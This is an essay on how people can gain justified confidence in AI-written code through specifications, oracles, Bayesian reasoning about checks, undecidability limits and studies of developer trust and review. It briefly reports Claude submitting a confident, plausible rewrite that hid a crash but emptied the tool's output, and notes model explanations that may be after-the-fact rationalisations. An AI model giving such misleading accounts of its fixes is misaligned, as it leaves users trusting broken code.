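# How users can gain justified confidence in AI-generated code without understanding the model

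## What justified confidence in a piece of code means

AI-generated code is code that a language model writes in response to a request, usually in ordinary language. Language models now write a large share of new software. Some of their users could read every line if they had the time, and others cannot read code at all. Neither the users nor the companies that build the models can find out in detail why a model produced one program rather than another. Anyone who wants to use the program on real data or real money therefore needs reasons to rely on it that do not depend on explaining the model.

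ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Here the claim is that the code is correct, and confidence in it is justified when it matches the strength of the evidence. Confidence is too high when a user feels certain after one successful run, and too low when a user gives only even odds to a program that has survived years of hard use.

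### How a model writes a program

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short fragment, such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes these probabilities as conditioned on the prompt, which may include a task description and the outline of a function. The surrounding software then draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore yield different programs, called samples, on different runs.

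Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness in a model's output but not reliably all of it, since parallel hardware can still introduce small differences (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025). Sometimes the variation is harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), 50 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 gave six distinct files, which differed in matters like variable names and spacing. But *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) reports earlier findings that models can switch between right and wrong behaviour on the same task. For this reason *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of security flaws in C++ code, drew three solutions per model for each task instead of one. A verdict on one program does not carry over to the next one the model writes, even for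 the same task.

To understand the model well enough to skip other checks, someone would have to show the path from the algorithm's inner functions and variables to the particular output, and have reasons to believe that the path is the real one (Durán 2025, *Beyond transparency*). *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018), a paper on computer simulations, divides this demand into having access to every step and being able to survey the steps, that is, to check them in the time a person has. Its example of a process that meets the demand is a tiny machine-code program run by someone who knows the hardware. She need not follow each electrical signal, because she already knows what a half-adder (the circuit that adds two binary digits) does and can treat it as a settled unit. With a language model, anyone who holds the network's numerical weights has access to every multiplication behind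 a token, but nobody can survey billions of them as reasons for that token.

### Correctness, oracles and two kinds of mistake

A program is correct if it does what its specification requires on every allowed input. The specification can be written in words, examples or logic, but without one, a program can't be called correct or incorrect. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) shows two nearly identical programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell, that compute the factorial of n (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). For n = 30, the Haskell program returns the right answer, a 33-digit number. The OCaml program returns 458793068007522304, because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap round when a result is too large. Whether the same code is correct therefore depends on the specification. If the specification allows inputs only up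 to 20, both programs are correct. If it allows 30, the OCaml program is wrong, and if it also requires an error message for negative numbers, the Haskell program is wrong too.

Checking a program's output requires a source for the right answer, called an oracle. It can be a person, an older program that people already trust, or a rule such as "the list must come out in ascending order". *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the field, notes that for many programs there is no easy way to know the right answer in advance, a difficulty known as "the oracle problem". The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. According to the survey, no test oracle is both in general,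 and when no automatic oracle is available, the last resort is a person with an informal idea of what the software should do.

A check on a whole program can falsely accept a wrong program or falsely reject a correct one. Even a sound oracle does not rule out false acceptance, because the check may never try an input on which the program fails.

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a crash in Vendetect, the firm's tool for finding copied code. The tool had crashed on a user's files, and the user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to fix it. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself) and submitted a long rewrite with a plausible explanation. The crash disappeared, but that was a bad check on the repair, because Vendetect's output was now empty. The tool's existing tests were a good check, and they failed. The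 real cause was that two of the user's files had names that differed only in capitalisation, on a computer that ignores the difference.

### Evidence about the producer and evidence about the product

Producer evidence is about whoever or whatever wrote the program, including its track record on similar work, its reputation and anything known about its internals. Product evidence is about the program itself, and people get it by running the code, reading it or proving things about it. Understanding the model would be producer evidence, but users who don't understand it can still rely on its track record and on all product evidence.

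People routinely rely on people and tools they do not understand. Few users of a pocket calculator could say how it computes a square root, but anyone can check the answer by squaring it. A homeowner who knows nothing of an electrician's reasoning hires her based on her licence and references, then has an inspector test the wiring. Programmers almost always run the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code without reading them.

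Trail of Bits rejects the comparison of language models to compilers, which is the one enthusiasts for AI-written code like best. A compiler must preserve the meaning of the source while changing its form, and any failure to do so is a bug. A language model comes with no such guarantee. In the firm's example, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated a C function that adds one to an integer into the obvious Python. None of them mentioned that C leaves the result undefined when the number grows too large, whereas Python returns a larger number. The example is weaker than it looks, since the Python agrees with the C wherever C defines an answer. But it does show a gap in the specification, because nobody specified whether the surrounding code depends on the overflow.

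*Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a programmer's blog post, argues that code from a fully deterministic language model would need as much review as before, because programming languages have a defined meaning and prompts do not. That defined meaning lets a compiler do the same well-described job for every user, so its millions of past successes are strong evidence that it will work the next time. Compilers took time to earn this trust, and O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* recalls that early ones were less dependable. A model's past successes are evidence about a new request only to the extent that the request resembles earlier ones.

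Durán defends reliance on opaque algorithms, but he doesn't think a good track record is enough to justify it. In 2016, a neural network sorted identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that this didn't justify believing that a given person was a criminal, partly because developers can get high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. He thinks reliability must also rest on sound methods, expert knowledge and scrutiny by a scientific community. A model's high score on a set of programming exercises calls for the same caution when judging a particular piece of its code.

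In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of hidden malicious code. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) quotes him but argues that a language model's reliability always depends on outside validation, because the model predicts likely text and holds no beliefs about its code. One can doubt the premise about beliefs and still accept the conclusion, because if nobody can inspect a producer's reasons, confidence in its code has to rest on its results.

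Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. For example, an equation may be hard to solve, but it is easy to check a solution by substituting it back in. *Automation and Validation* concludes that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if the user can identify the other 10%. In a Cambridge lecture, *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) turns this into a design rule that developers should build systems that reject bad code automatically if the code's author is not trustworthy.

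### How much a passed check should raise confidence

Bayes' theorem joins the two kinds of evidence. In its most convenient form it uses odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the program is correct before the check, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. When a program passes, the likelihood ratio is the share of correct programs that pass the check divided by the share of wrong programs that pass it. Evidence about the producer mostly sets the prior odds, and the check on the program itself provides the likelihood ratio.

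Suppose that 70% of a model's programs for a certain kind of task are correct, and that a check passes every correct program and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 programs, the 700 correct ones pass, and so do 60 of the 300 wrong ones. A program that passes therefore has a 700 in 760 chance of being correct, or 92%. In terms of odds, a pass multiplies the prior odds of 700 to 300 by a likelihood ratio of 5 (1 divided by 0.2), which gives 700 to 60. If the check passes only 2% of wrong programs, 6 of them pass instead of 60, and confidence after a pass rises to 99%.

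| Correct before the check | After a pass, if 20% of wrong programs pass | After a pass, if 2% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 96% |
| 70% | 92% | 99% |
| 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

With the weak check, the user's confidence should depend heavily on whether the model is good at this kind of task. The strict check makes up for most of the difference, so a user who knows little about the model can still reach high confidence. A check that wrong programs pass as often as correct ones has a ratio of 1 and gives no evidence that the code is correct, however long it takes to run.

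If the weak check also rejected 10% of correct programs, confidence after a pass would fall only from 92% to 91%. But a failure would no longer prove the program wrong, because 70 of the 310 rejected programs would be correct.

Researchers use the same reasoning when a model writes both the code and the tests, but they must also account for the possibility that the oracle is wrong. *CVeDRL* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to examine when passing a generated test should raise belief that a program is correct. By the rule above, a pass should do so only when correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. *BACE* (2026) treats each test result as a reading from a "noisy sensor", with separate probabilities for wrong code passing a valid test, correct code passing a broken test, and wrong code passing a broken test. *CoSPlay* (2026) makes the simpler assumption that correct code always fails an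 incorrect test.

The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. The 70% has to come from tasks like the one at hand. The 20% has to reflect the mistakes this model makes, which tend to look plausible, so a check that catches crude slips may miss many of them. A second check multiplies the odds again, but by its full factor only if it does not tend to miss the same mistakes as the first. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), how much confidence is enough depends on the claim and on the decision that rests on it. A probability of 92% may be enough for a script that renames holiday photographs, but it is not enough for one that pays salaries.

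### What no checker can decide

An ideal automatic check, with no false acceptances and no false rejections for any program and any specification, cannot exist. Around 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) lists memory safety and the equivalence of two programs among these undecidable properties.

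No checker can always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly, because such a checker could also be used to tell whether any program P stops on any input x, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. To test P on x, one would write a new program that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts its list by a method known to work. The new program sorts correctly if P stops on x and never reaches the sorting if P does not, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether P stops. The limit applies equally to code written by humans, and a fully transparent model would not lift it.

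This limit applies to a single method that must work for all programs, but users mostly care about one program. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives an example in C. The program reads an equation and tries whole numbers from zero upwards until it finds a solution. No analyser can correctly predict for every equation whether the search will end. But the search clearly ends at 2 for x² − 4 = 0 and never ends for x² + 1 = 0, since no whole number has a negative square.

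Bernardi and colleagues explain that no tool can settle every property of every program in finite time without human help, so working tools give up some of these requirements. Some restrict the language. For example, Rocq, a system for writing programs and proofs, permits only forms of recursion that are certain to end. Type systems reject programs that mix up kinds of data, but they also reject some harmless programs.

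Another option is to ask the model for a proof along with the program. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, leading models came close to specialised analysers at predicting whether particular programs stop, but often failed to produce a valid proof. A prediction without a proof is one more check with an error rate, and the updating rule applies to it as to any other. A proof is different because, as *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes, an algorithm can always decide whether a given proof follows the rules. The model then has the hard task of finding the proof, and the checker can reject any program that lacks a valid one. This will reject some correct programs, which would waste much of a human author's work, but a user can ask a model for another sample.

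## How a model's opacity affects predictability and trust

A developer who tells a researcher that her trust in a coding assistant is 6 out of 10 is reporting her stated trust. If she then commits the assistant's code, which means adding it to the project's permanent record, she has relied on it. Her reliance is appropriate if she accepts correct code and rejects incorrect code. Measuring this requires knowing which programs were correct, then counting how many of those she accepted and how many incorrect ones she rejected. Of these three measures, only appropriate reliance is directly relevant to whether her confidence is justified.

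Studies rarely measure all of these at once. For example, *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and measures it by questionnaire. It leaves out how often programmers accept suggestions, because acceptance is a behaviour.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 are correct. Anna accepts all 100. Ben accepts 76 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Carla is suspicious and accepts only half of each kind, 40 correct and 10 wrong. Of the programs Ben accepts, 95% are correct, compared with 80% for both Anna and Carla. Carla's suspicion therefore doesn't make the programs she accepts any more reliable. A person's acceptance is evidence that a program is correct only if that person accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones. A study in which everything the AI produces is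 correct cannot measure this difference, however many people take part.

### What makes a code model hard to predict

The OCaml factorial program from the last section fails predictably on large inputs. Anyone who knows the fixed size of OCaml's integers can work out that 20 is the largest input it handles correctly. Nobody can work out a language model's failures this way, so users have to learn from experience which tasks it fails on and how.

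Variation between runs makes a model's failures harder to predict, and how much it matters depends on whether the failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. Model A always succeeds on four fifths of tasks and always fails on the rest, while model B has an 80% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task. Users can learn which tasks not to give model A, but every task carries the same risk with model B, though a second run will often succeed where the first failed. Real models mix the two patterns, and a user can't tell from a single failure which pattern it fits.

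The wording of a request also affects the output. Two requests that mean the same to a person are different inputs to the network, and once an early token differs, all the later ones depend on the change. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the model repaired a file-upload function, one developer got a warning about denial-of-service attacks only because he asked whether any other security concerns remained. He admitted he hadn't thought of such attacks.

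The prompt usually includes the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. Another developer in the same study complained that, within one chat, the model mixed her old instructions with her new ones even when she told it not to. In Shah and colleagues' study, 11 of 71 students wrote that the results depended on the quality of their prompts. These accounts show that users notice the effect, but to measure its size, a researcher would have to send many paraphrases of one request to the same model and count how often a rewording turned a correct program into a wrong one.

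A model's success on a hard task is a poor guide to how it will do on an easier one. One student who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to add a feature to a large program reported that it designed the feature well but could not handle the edge cases. Another reported having to find the file for a menu item by hand because Copilot could not, even with the whole code base to search. Of the 26 students whose trust fell during the project, eight mentioned this inability to locate the right code. A person who can design a feature can normally find the menu it belongs in, and a user who expects the same of a model will check the wrong parts of its work.

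Bad code from a model tends to look like good code. The model picks likely tokens, so its names, layout and comments follow the usual conventions whether or not the logic is right. Among human programmers, a messy file can be a sign that the author struggled with the task. If a model's wrong programs are as tidy as its correct ones, tidiness doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart. One developer in Bappy and colleagues' study said that the assistant sometimes "says garbage very confidently", describing parts of the code base that did not exist.

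What users have learned about a model can also go out of date, because providers replace their models and a track record applies only to the version that produced it. Pareek and colleagues, as summarised by Bappy and colleagues, compared ways of regaining people's trust after an AI had failed and found that updating the model worked best. Renewed trust is reasonable if the update fixed the fault, but users know less about where the new version will fail until they have tried it on their own tasks.

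### What developers say they trust and check

Sonar, which sells code-checking software, published a survey of over 1,100 developers in January 2026. 96% said they do not fully trust that AI-generated code is functionally correct, but only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. Sonar presents this gap as a failure to act on justified doubts.

Both numbers are less dramatic than they sound. A developer who is 95% sure of a program does not fully trust it, so almost any sensible person should answer "not fully". BetaNews' *Developers don’t trust AI-generated code* (2026) dropped the word "fully" and reported that 96% do not trust the code to be correct. Similarly, a developer who checks nine changes out of ten does not always check, but the headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* says that nearly half of developers don't check at all because reviewing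 AI code takes more effort. 38% of developers did say that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, but that does not mean they skip the review because of it.

Whether skipping a check is a mistake depends on the code. According to ITPro, 88% of the developers used AI for prototypes and 58% for internal software that their business depends on. Running a prototype without reading its code may be reasonable. The 48% figure does not separate prototypes from code that handles customers' money, so it measures reliance but not whether that reliance is appropriate.

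ITPro reports that 61% of the developers surveyed agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. According to BetaNews, 66% of the less experienced developers agreed, and 40% of them found AI code harder to review than human code. This group also reported the largest productivity gains, at 40%. They seem to get the most code from the tools and also have the most trouble telling whether it works.

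Sonar has a commercial interest in these results, because its main product, SonarQube, checks code. According to Sonar's summary of the survey, SonarQube users are 44% less likely than non-users to have outages caused by AI-generated code. That comparison does not show that SonarQube prevents outages, since companies that pay for a code checker probably take more care in other ways.

The successor, Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, came out in November 2026 with the headline that AI writes 65% of committed code and 76% of developers cannot verify it fast enough. NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers’ Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds* describes the first figure more carefully, as code that AI "generates or significantly assists with". In the January survey, the share was 42%, and developers expected it to reach 65% by 2027. The 76% figure concerns time rather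 than trust, since a developer can know exactly how to check a program but not have time to do it.

For comparison, ITPro cites a 2025 survey by another software company, Cloudsmith, in which 67% said they actively review code before deployment. The two figures can't show a trend because "actively review" is a looser standard than "always check". But about a third of Cloudsmith's respondents did not claim to meet even the looser standard, which suggests that Sonar did not make up the problem.

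A much larger survey had similar findings on workload. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* reports that JetBrains, which has a commercial interest because it sells programming tools, received valid answers from 28,945 developers in 2026. Of these, 58% said they spend more time reviewing AI output, 42% said they spend more time correcting or rewriting it, and 38% said they have trouble getting the result they want.

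Among developers with one or two years of experience, 60% rated AI solutions as slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. This is consistent with the Sonar finding that less experienced developers are more likely to call AI code unreliable, because a beginner may well think both that the model writes better code than she does and that she can't tell when it is wrong.

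In a LeadDev survey of 377 people, reported by Inc. Russia, only 26% were sure they understood AI-generated code as well as human-written code. All these surveys relied on self-reports, and none compared the code developers accepted with the code that worked.

### How trust changes with use

In 2025, Shah and colleagues followed their 71 students in an advanced software engineering course at the University of California, San Diego, through a lecture and a project. About half had never used Copilot. In the 80-minute lecture, the instructor spent ten minutes on how language models work, including their randomness, and pointed out Copilot's mistakes during demonstrations. The students then had ten days to add a "Go to Definition" command to a program of roughly 23,500 lines with Copilot's help. They rated their agreement with six statements three times, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shortens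 four of the statements and gives the average rating for each.

| Statement | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know what will happen next time, because I understand how Copilot behaves | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| The output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I believe the output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
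| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Overall trust rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. Students' feeling that they could predict Copilot rose much more, mostly during the lecture, when they had spent only 13 minutes using it on a task of their own. They were not asked to say in advance which tasks Copilot would get right, so the study cannot show whether this feeling was accurate. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the lecture. The increase is a little odd because the students had just learned that Copilot's output is partly random, but they may have meant only that it no longer surprised them.

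When the researchers asked students directly whether their trust had changed, 49% said it had risen after the lecture and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code from Copilot as a reason, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Judging the tool by its results is sensible, but each student saw results from only one project, and because the output varies, two students can get code of quite different quality from the same tool.

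After the project, more than a third of all the students wrote that Copilot requires a competent programmer, meaning that they had to find, write or debug some part themselves. This is closer to knowing where the tool fails than any of the ratings are. Being able to do that work is also an advantage that users who cannot program lack.

### Doubts that do not lead to checks

The developers in Bappy and colleagues' study spoke cautiously about AI code. Most rated their trust in it between 4 and 7 out of 10, and some compared the assistant to a junior colleague whose work needs review. They then chose one of three coding tasks whose descriptions deliberately left out security, and only two of the 14 developers caught a security problem.

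One of them had asked for a web service that lets people update their profiles. Gemini's code took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of from a secure login session, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. She spotted this immediately. The second was the developer who asked about remaining concerns. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that was still insecure.

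Bappy and colleagues interviewed the 14 participants about security just before the task, which should have made them more alert than usual. The researchers write in one place that none of the participants mentioned security in their first prompts, and in another that 12 did not. Either way, most participants did not ask the model to avoid the risks they had just described.

The study is small, and the setting was artificial. One developer who was satisfied with the result said he would not have been satisfied with it in his actual job. Bappy and colleagues also report that experience with AI did not predict who caught the flaws, but with only two successes, they could hardly have found a pattern. A more useful finding is that the developers trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally. A trust rating of 6 out of 10 may be fair on average but far too high for the code that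 decides who can change a profile.

An earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, cited by Shah and colleagues and by Bappy and colleagues, measured both the security of participants' code and their confidence in it. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. A survey of trust alone would not have revealed this mismatch. The experiment used an older assistant, so the size of the effect may have changed.

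Some users don't intend to inspect the code at all. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for programming by conversation with a model, with little thought for technical detail. In *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) analysed 134 Reddit and LinkedIn posts about it, with over 5,000 comments, and interviewed 11 people who practise it. They report that vibe coders run the program, look at the result and ask for changes if it isn't what they wanted. Vibe coders rarely write down beforehand what the program should do.

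According to Pimenova and colleagues, trust governs how far people delegate work to the AI or build the program with it, and it also sustains "flow", the absorbed state in which work feels effortless. Vibe coders therefore have a reason to trust the model that is unrelated to whether its code is correct, because stopping to check would interrupt their flow. But they also frequently complained about reliability, debugging and the burden of review. The study cannot show how often their trust was misplaced, because the researchers studied what people wrote and said and did not test their programs.

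For people who cannot read code, looking at the output may be the only check they know. *Beyond The Final Answer* (pairprogramming, 2025) reposts a passage in which Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues described this in the earlier years of code-writing language models. Users of a tool called GridBook typed a request in ordinary language and saw the system's formula and its result. They judged the formula mostly by "eyeballing" the result, and seldom read the formula or tested it rigorously.

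Users can catch some errors by looking at the output, such as an average age of 430 or a chart with no bars. But a total that leaves out the last row of a table looks like any other total, so a user who does not know the right answer cannot see that it is wrong. Sarkar and colleagues add that people with little confidence in their own computer skills may overestimate the AI's accuracy. They also doubt that end users can spot weaknesses in security or speed, which can exist even when the result looks correct.

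Liao and Sundar's model of trust, which Shah and colleagues use as their framework, helps to explain the habit. In this model, users never observe an AI's real ability, so they judge it by cues such as its output or a list of the files it consulted. They assess these cues either by careful evaluation or by rules of thumb, which are quicker but lead to more errors. Users who cannot evaluate the code carefully must rely on rules of thumb, under which fluent code and a confident tone count in a model's favor.

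### Whether explanations help

An opaque model might be easier to judge if it explained its output. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 34 people who knew some Python. They reviewed nine proposed changes to a public collection of algorithms; the project's maintainers had accepted four of the changes and rejected five. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change before the participant decided.

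Each participant saw three changes with only the recommendation and three with a list of reasons averaging about 320 words. For the other three, the model added detailed explanations, which appeared when the participant pointed at highlighted parts of the code. After each set of three, participants rated their trust on seven statements.

| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 | Decisions that matched the AI's recommendation |
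|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

Trust was highest with full explanations, and agreement with moderate ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that a detailed explanation gives readers more to object to, while a short one is just enough to sound reasonable. They rightly offer this only as a hypothesis, because the differences between full and moderate explanations were not statistically significant on either measure. After correction for multiple comparisons, trust was significantly higher with full explanations than with no explanation, and agreement was significantly higher with moderate explanations than with no explanation. A faulty shuffling procedure also paired some changes with some conditions too often, so part of the difference may come from the changes themselves.

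The recommendations were equally accurate in all three conditions, so the trust figure does not show better judgement. Participants who saw full explanations were more inclined to agree that they could count on the system to be correct all the time, but their ratings of how predictable its outputs were did not differ significantly.

The agreement figure fails for a different reason. Every recommendation matched the maintainers' decision, so the 89% measures only how often people accepted good advice, not how often they would have accepted bad advice. Suppose that people with moderate explanations would also follow 60% of wrong recommendations, and people with full explanations only 20%. The ratio of good to bad advice followed would then be about 1.5 for moderate explanations and nearly 4 for full ones, so full explanations would be much better despite their lower agreement. These figures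 are invented, and others could just as easily favor moderate explanations. Gao and colleagues say that they cannot draw conclusions about wrong recommendations, and they propose a larger experiment that combines each level of explanation with both correct and flawed advice.

Closer reading did not always help, either. One participant found GPT-4o's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the model's recommendation to reject the change, and so accepted it. This is the kind of scrutiny one would hope for, but the maintainers had also rejected the change. Their decision is an imperfect test of whether code works, since a project can reject working code because of its style. The participants themselves cited maintainability, including readability, more often than any other kind of reason.

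Such an explanation may also not describe what produced the recommendation. GPT-4o wrote the detailed explanations in a separate step, after it had given its recommendation and reasons, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may be rationalisations after the fact. They therefore leave the model as opaque as before. Probes, which are small classifiers, are trained on a model's internal activations, but they predict properties such as correctness and do not supply reasons.

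An explanation can still be useful if it points to something the reader can check. If the model writes that a function fails on an empty list, the reader can run the function on an empty list. The result is evidence about the program whether or not the explanation gives the model's real reason. A reader who cannot run or read the code cannot make this check, so the explanation gives them only another fluent statement to judge by.

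Other changes to how assistants present code may help more. Shah and colleagues report that developers interviewed by Wang and colleagues wanted some indication of Copilot's confidence in a suggestion, such as a numerical score. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often trusted insecure suggestions, including the outdated hashing method MD5, but used insecure code less when they had security prompts and guidelines. They also cite Lee and colleagues, who found that when people saw several answers from a model, some of them conflicting, they relied on it less uncritically and their comprehension improved. Bappy and colleagues suspect assistants that offer a single "best" suggestion discourage the critical reading that a security review needs.

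## Stating what the code should do

Even a careful reviewer cannot tell whether a program is right without knowing what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks a model to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 2, 3], that could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3]. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. The intended solution drops every repeated number, but the exercise's description fits both readings.

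*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows that a model typically replies with one line of Python that keeps one copy of each number. A user could run that line on a million lists, or even prove that it always keeps exactly one copy, without learning that it does the wrong job. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". A human programmer who noticed the ambiguity would ask the user about it. A model can ask too, but when it doesn't, the user gets whichever reading the most likely tokens produce.

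### What each kind of specification costs and catches

Users can state what they want in several forms. The table shows them for a user who wants [1, 3].

| Form | Example | What it takes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Remove duplicates" | A few seconds | Which reading the user means |
| Input-output example | [1, 2, 2, 3] gives [1, 3] | Working out one right answer | Every other input |
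| General property | The output is never longer than the input | Finding a rule that always holds | Which reading the user means, and much else |
| Slow reference program | Count each number's appearances in the whole list and keep it if the count is 1 | Writing a second program and trusting it | Any input on which nobody compares the two programs |
| Postcondition | The output contains a number exactly when the input contains it once | Precise logic | The order of the output, and repeats within it |

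A computer can check every form except prose. The example is the most useful for the effort it takes, because the two readings give different results for that list. An example saying that [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3] would have taken as much effort to write without showing which reading is intended. Both readings also satisfy the general property, so testing it can't distinguish between them, however many random inputs a tool tries, though it would catch a program that adds numbers to the list.

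A reference program can be slow because it only has to supply correct answers for tests. The one in the table needs about a trillion comparisons for a list of a million numbers, but it runs instantly on a list of ten, and it is short enough to check by eye.

A postcondition states what must be true of a function's output, and a precondition states what must be true of its input. A square-root function, for example, may have the precondition that its input is not negative. A program can check such conditions while it runs, or a verifier can try to prove them for all permitted inputs. The table gives Lahiri's postcondition in words. It is still incomplete, because for the input [1, 2, 2, 3] it allows the output [3, 1] and even [1, 1, 3].

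At the far end of Lahiri's range, a specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the code from it. In the 3DGen system, models translate the written standards for network messages into a specialised language, and a compiler turns the result into proven message-reading code. 3DGen has produced such code for 20 message formats. Someone must still check that the translation matches the written standard.

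### Asking the user about tests

TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, asks users to judge examples instead of inventing them. The user describes a function in ordinary language, and the model writes a batch of candidate programs and tests, each test with an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program, then shows the user one test. The user answers yes if the output is what they want, no if it isn't, and "undefined" if the function should never receive that input. TiCoder drops the programs that fail the test after a yes, those that pass it after a no, and none after "undefined". It repeats this for a few rounds, then presents the remaining programs and the approved tests.

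To choose which test to ask the user about, TiCoder counts how many programs pass and fail each one, then scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. Suppose that six of ten programs keep one copy of each number and four drop repeated numbers entirely. The test "[1, 2, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3]" then scores 4/6, or 0.67. The test "[1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3]" scores 0, since all ten programs pass it. TiCoder therefore asks about [1, 2, 2, 3]. If the user answers no, it removes the six programs that pass. But if all ten programs keep one copy, both tests score 0, and the ranking no longer favours [1, 2, 2, 3], even though only that test checks how repeated numbers are handled.

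Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested the method with 15 programmers. Nine of them worked or studied in academia, although Lahiri calls the group professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five programs, one correct and four incorrect ones from GPT-3.5, and participants had to say which one, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five programs. The other two first asked participants about two tests and removed programs based on their answers.

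| | No questions | Yes or no to each test | Participant supplies each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Only the yes-or-no version improved correctness significantly. Both versions reduced mental load significantly, while the differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. Without questions, participants were wrong more often than right, yet their average confidence was well above the middle of the scale. With yes-or-no questions, correct judgements doubled and confidence rose by less than a fifth. The match between confidence and correctness very likely improved, although the confidence scale does not measure probability.

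Having fewer programs to choose from explains only a little of the gain. Participants who answered correctly had three or four programs left, so a blind guess would be right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. The larger limitation is that the researchers told participants what each function should do and answered their questions about it. The study therefore shows that tests help people judge code when they already know what it should do, but not that tests help them work out what they want.

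In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. The answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that some people who accepted 0 might therefore have accepted 3 if it had been proposed. A wrong answer makes TiCoder drop every correct program, so the researchers consider an option to skip a question essential.

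To test TiCoder on more tasks, the researchers replaced the user with a hidden reference program that always answered correctly. On MBPP, a set of 427 beginners' exercises, one yes-or-no answer raised the share of correct first choices for one version of GPT-4 from 67% to 82%, and five answers raised it to 84%. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits. In about 13% of the exercises, none of the model's 100 programs was correct, so no answer could have helped. The paper also reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points when the simulated user supplies outputs, but the gains in its detailed results for seven models average about 33 points.

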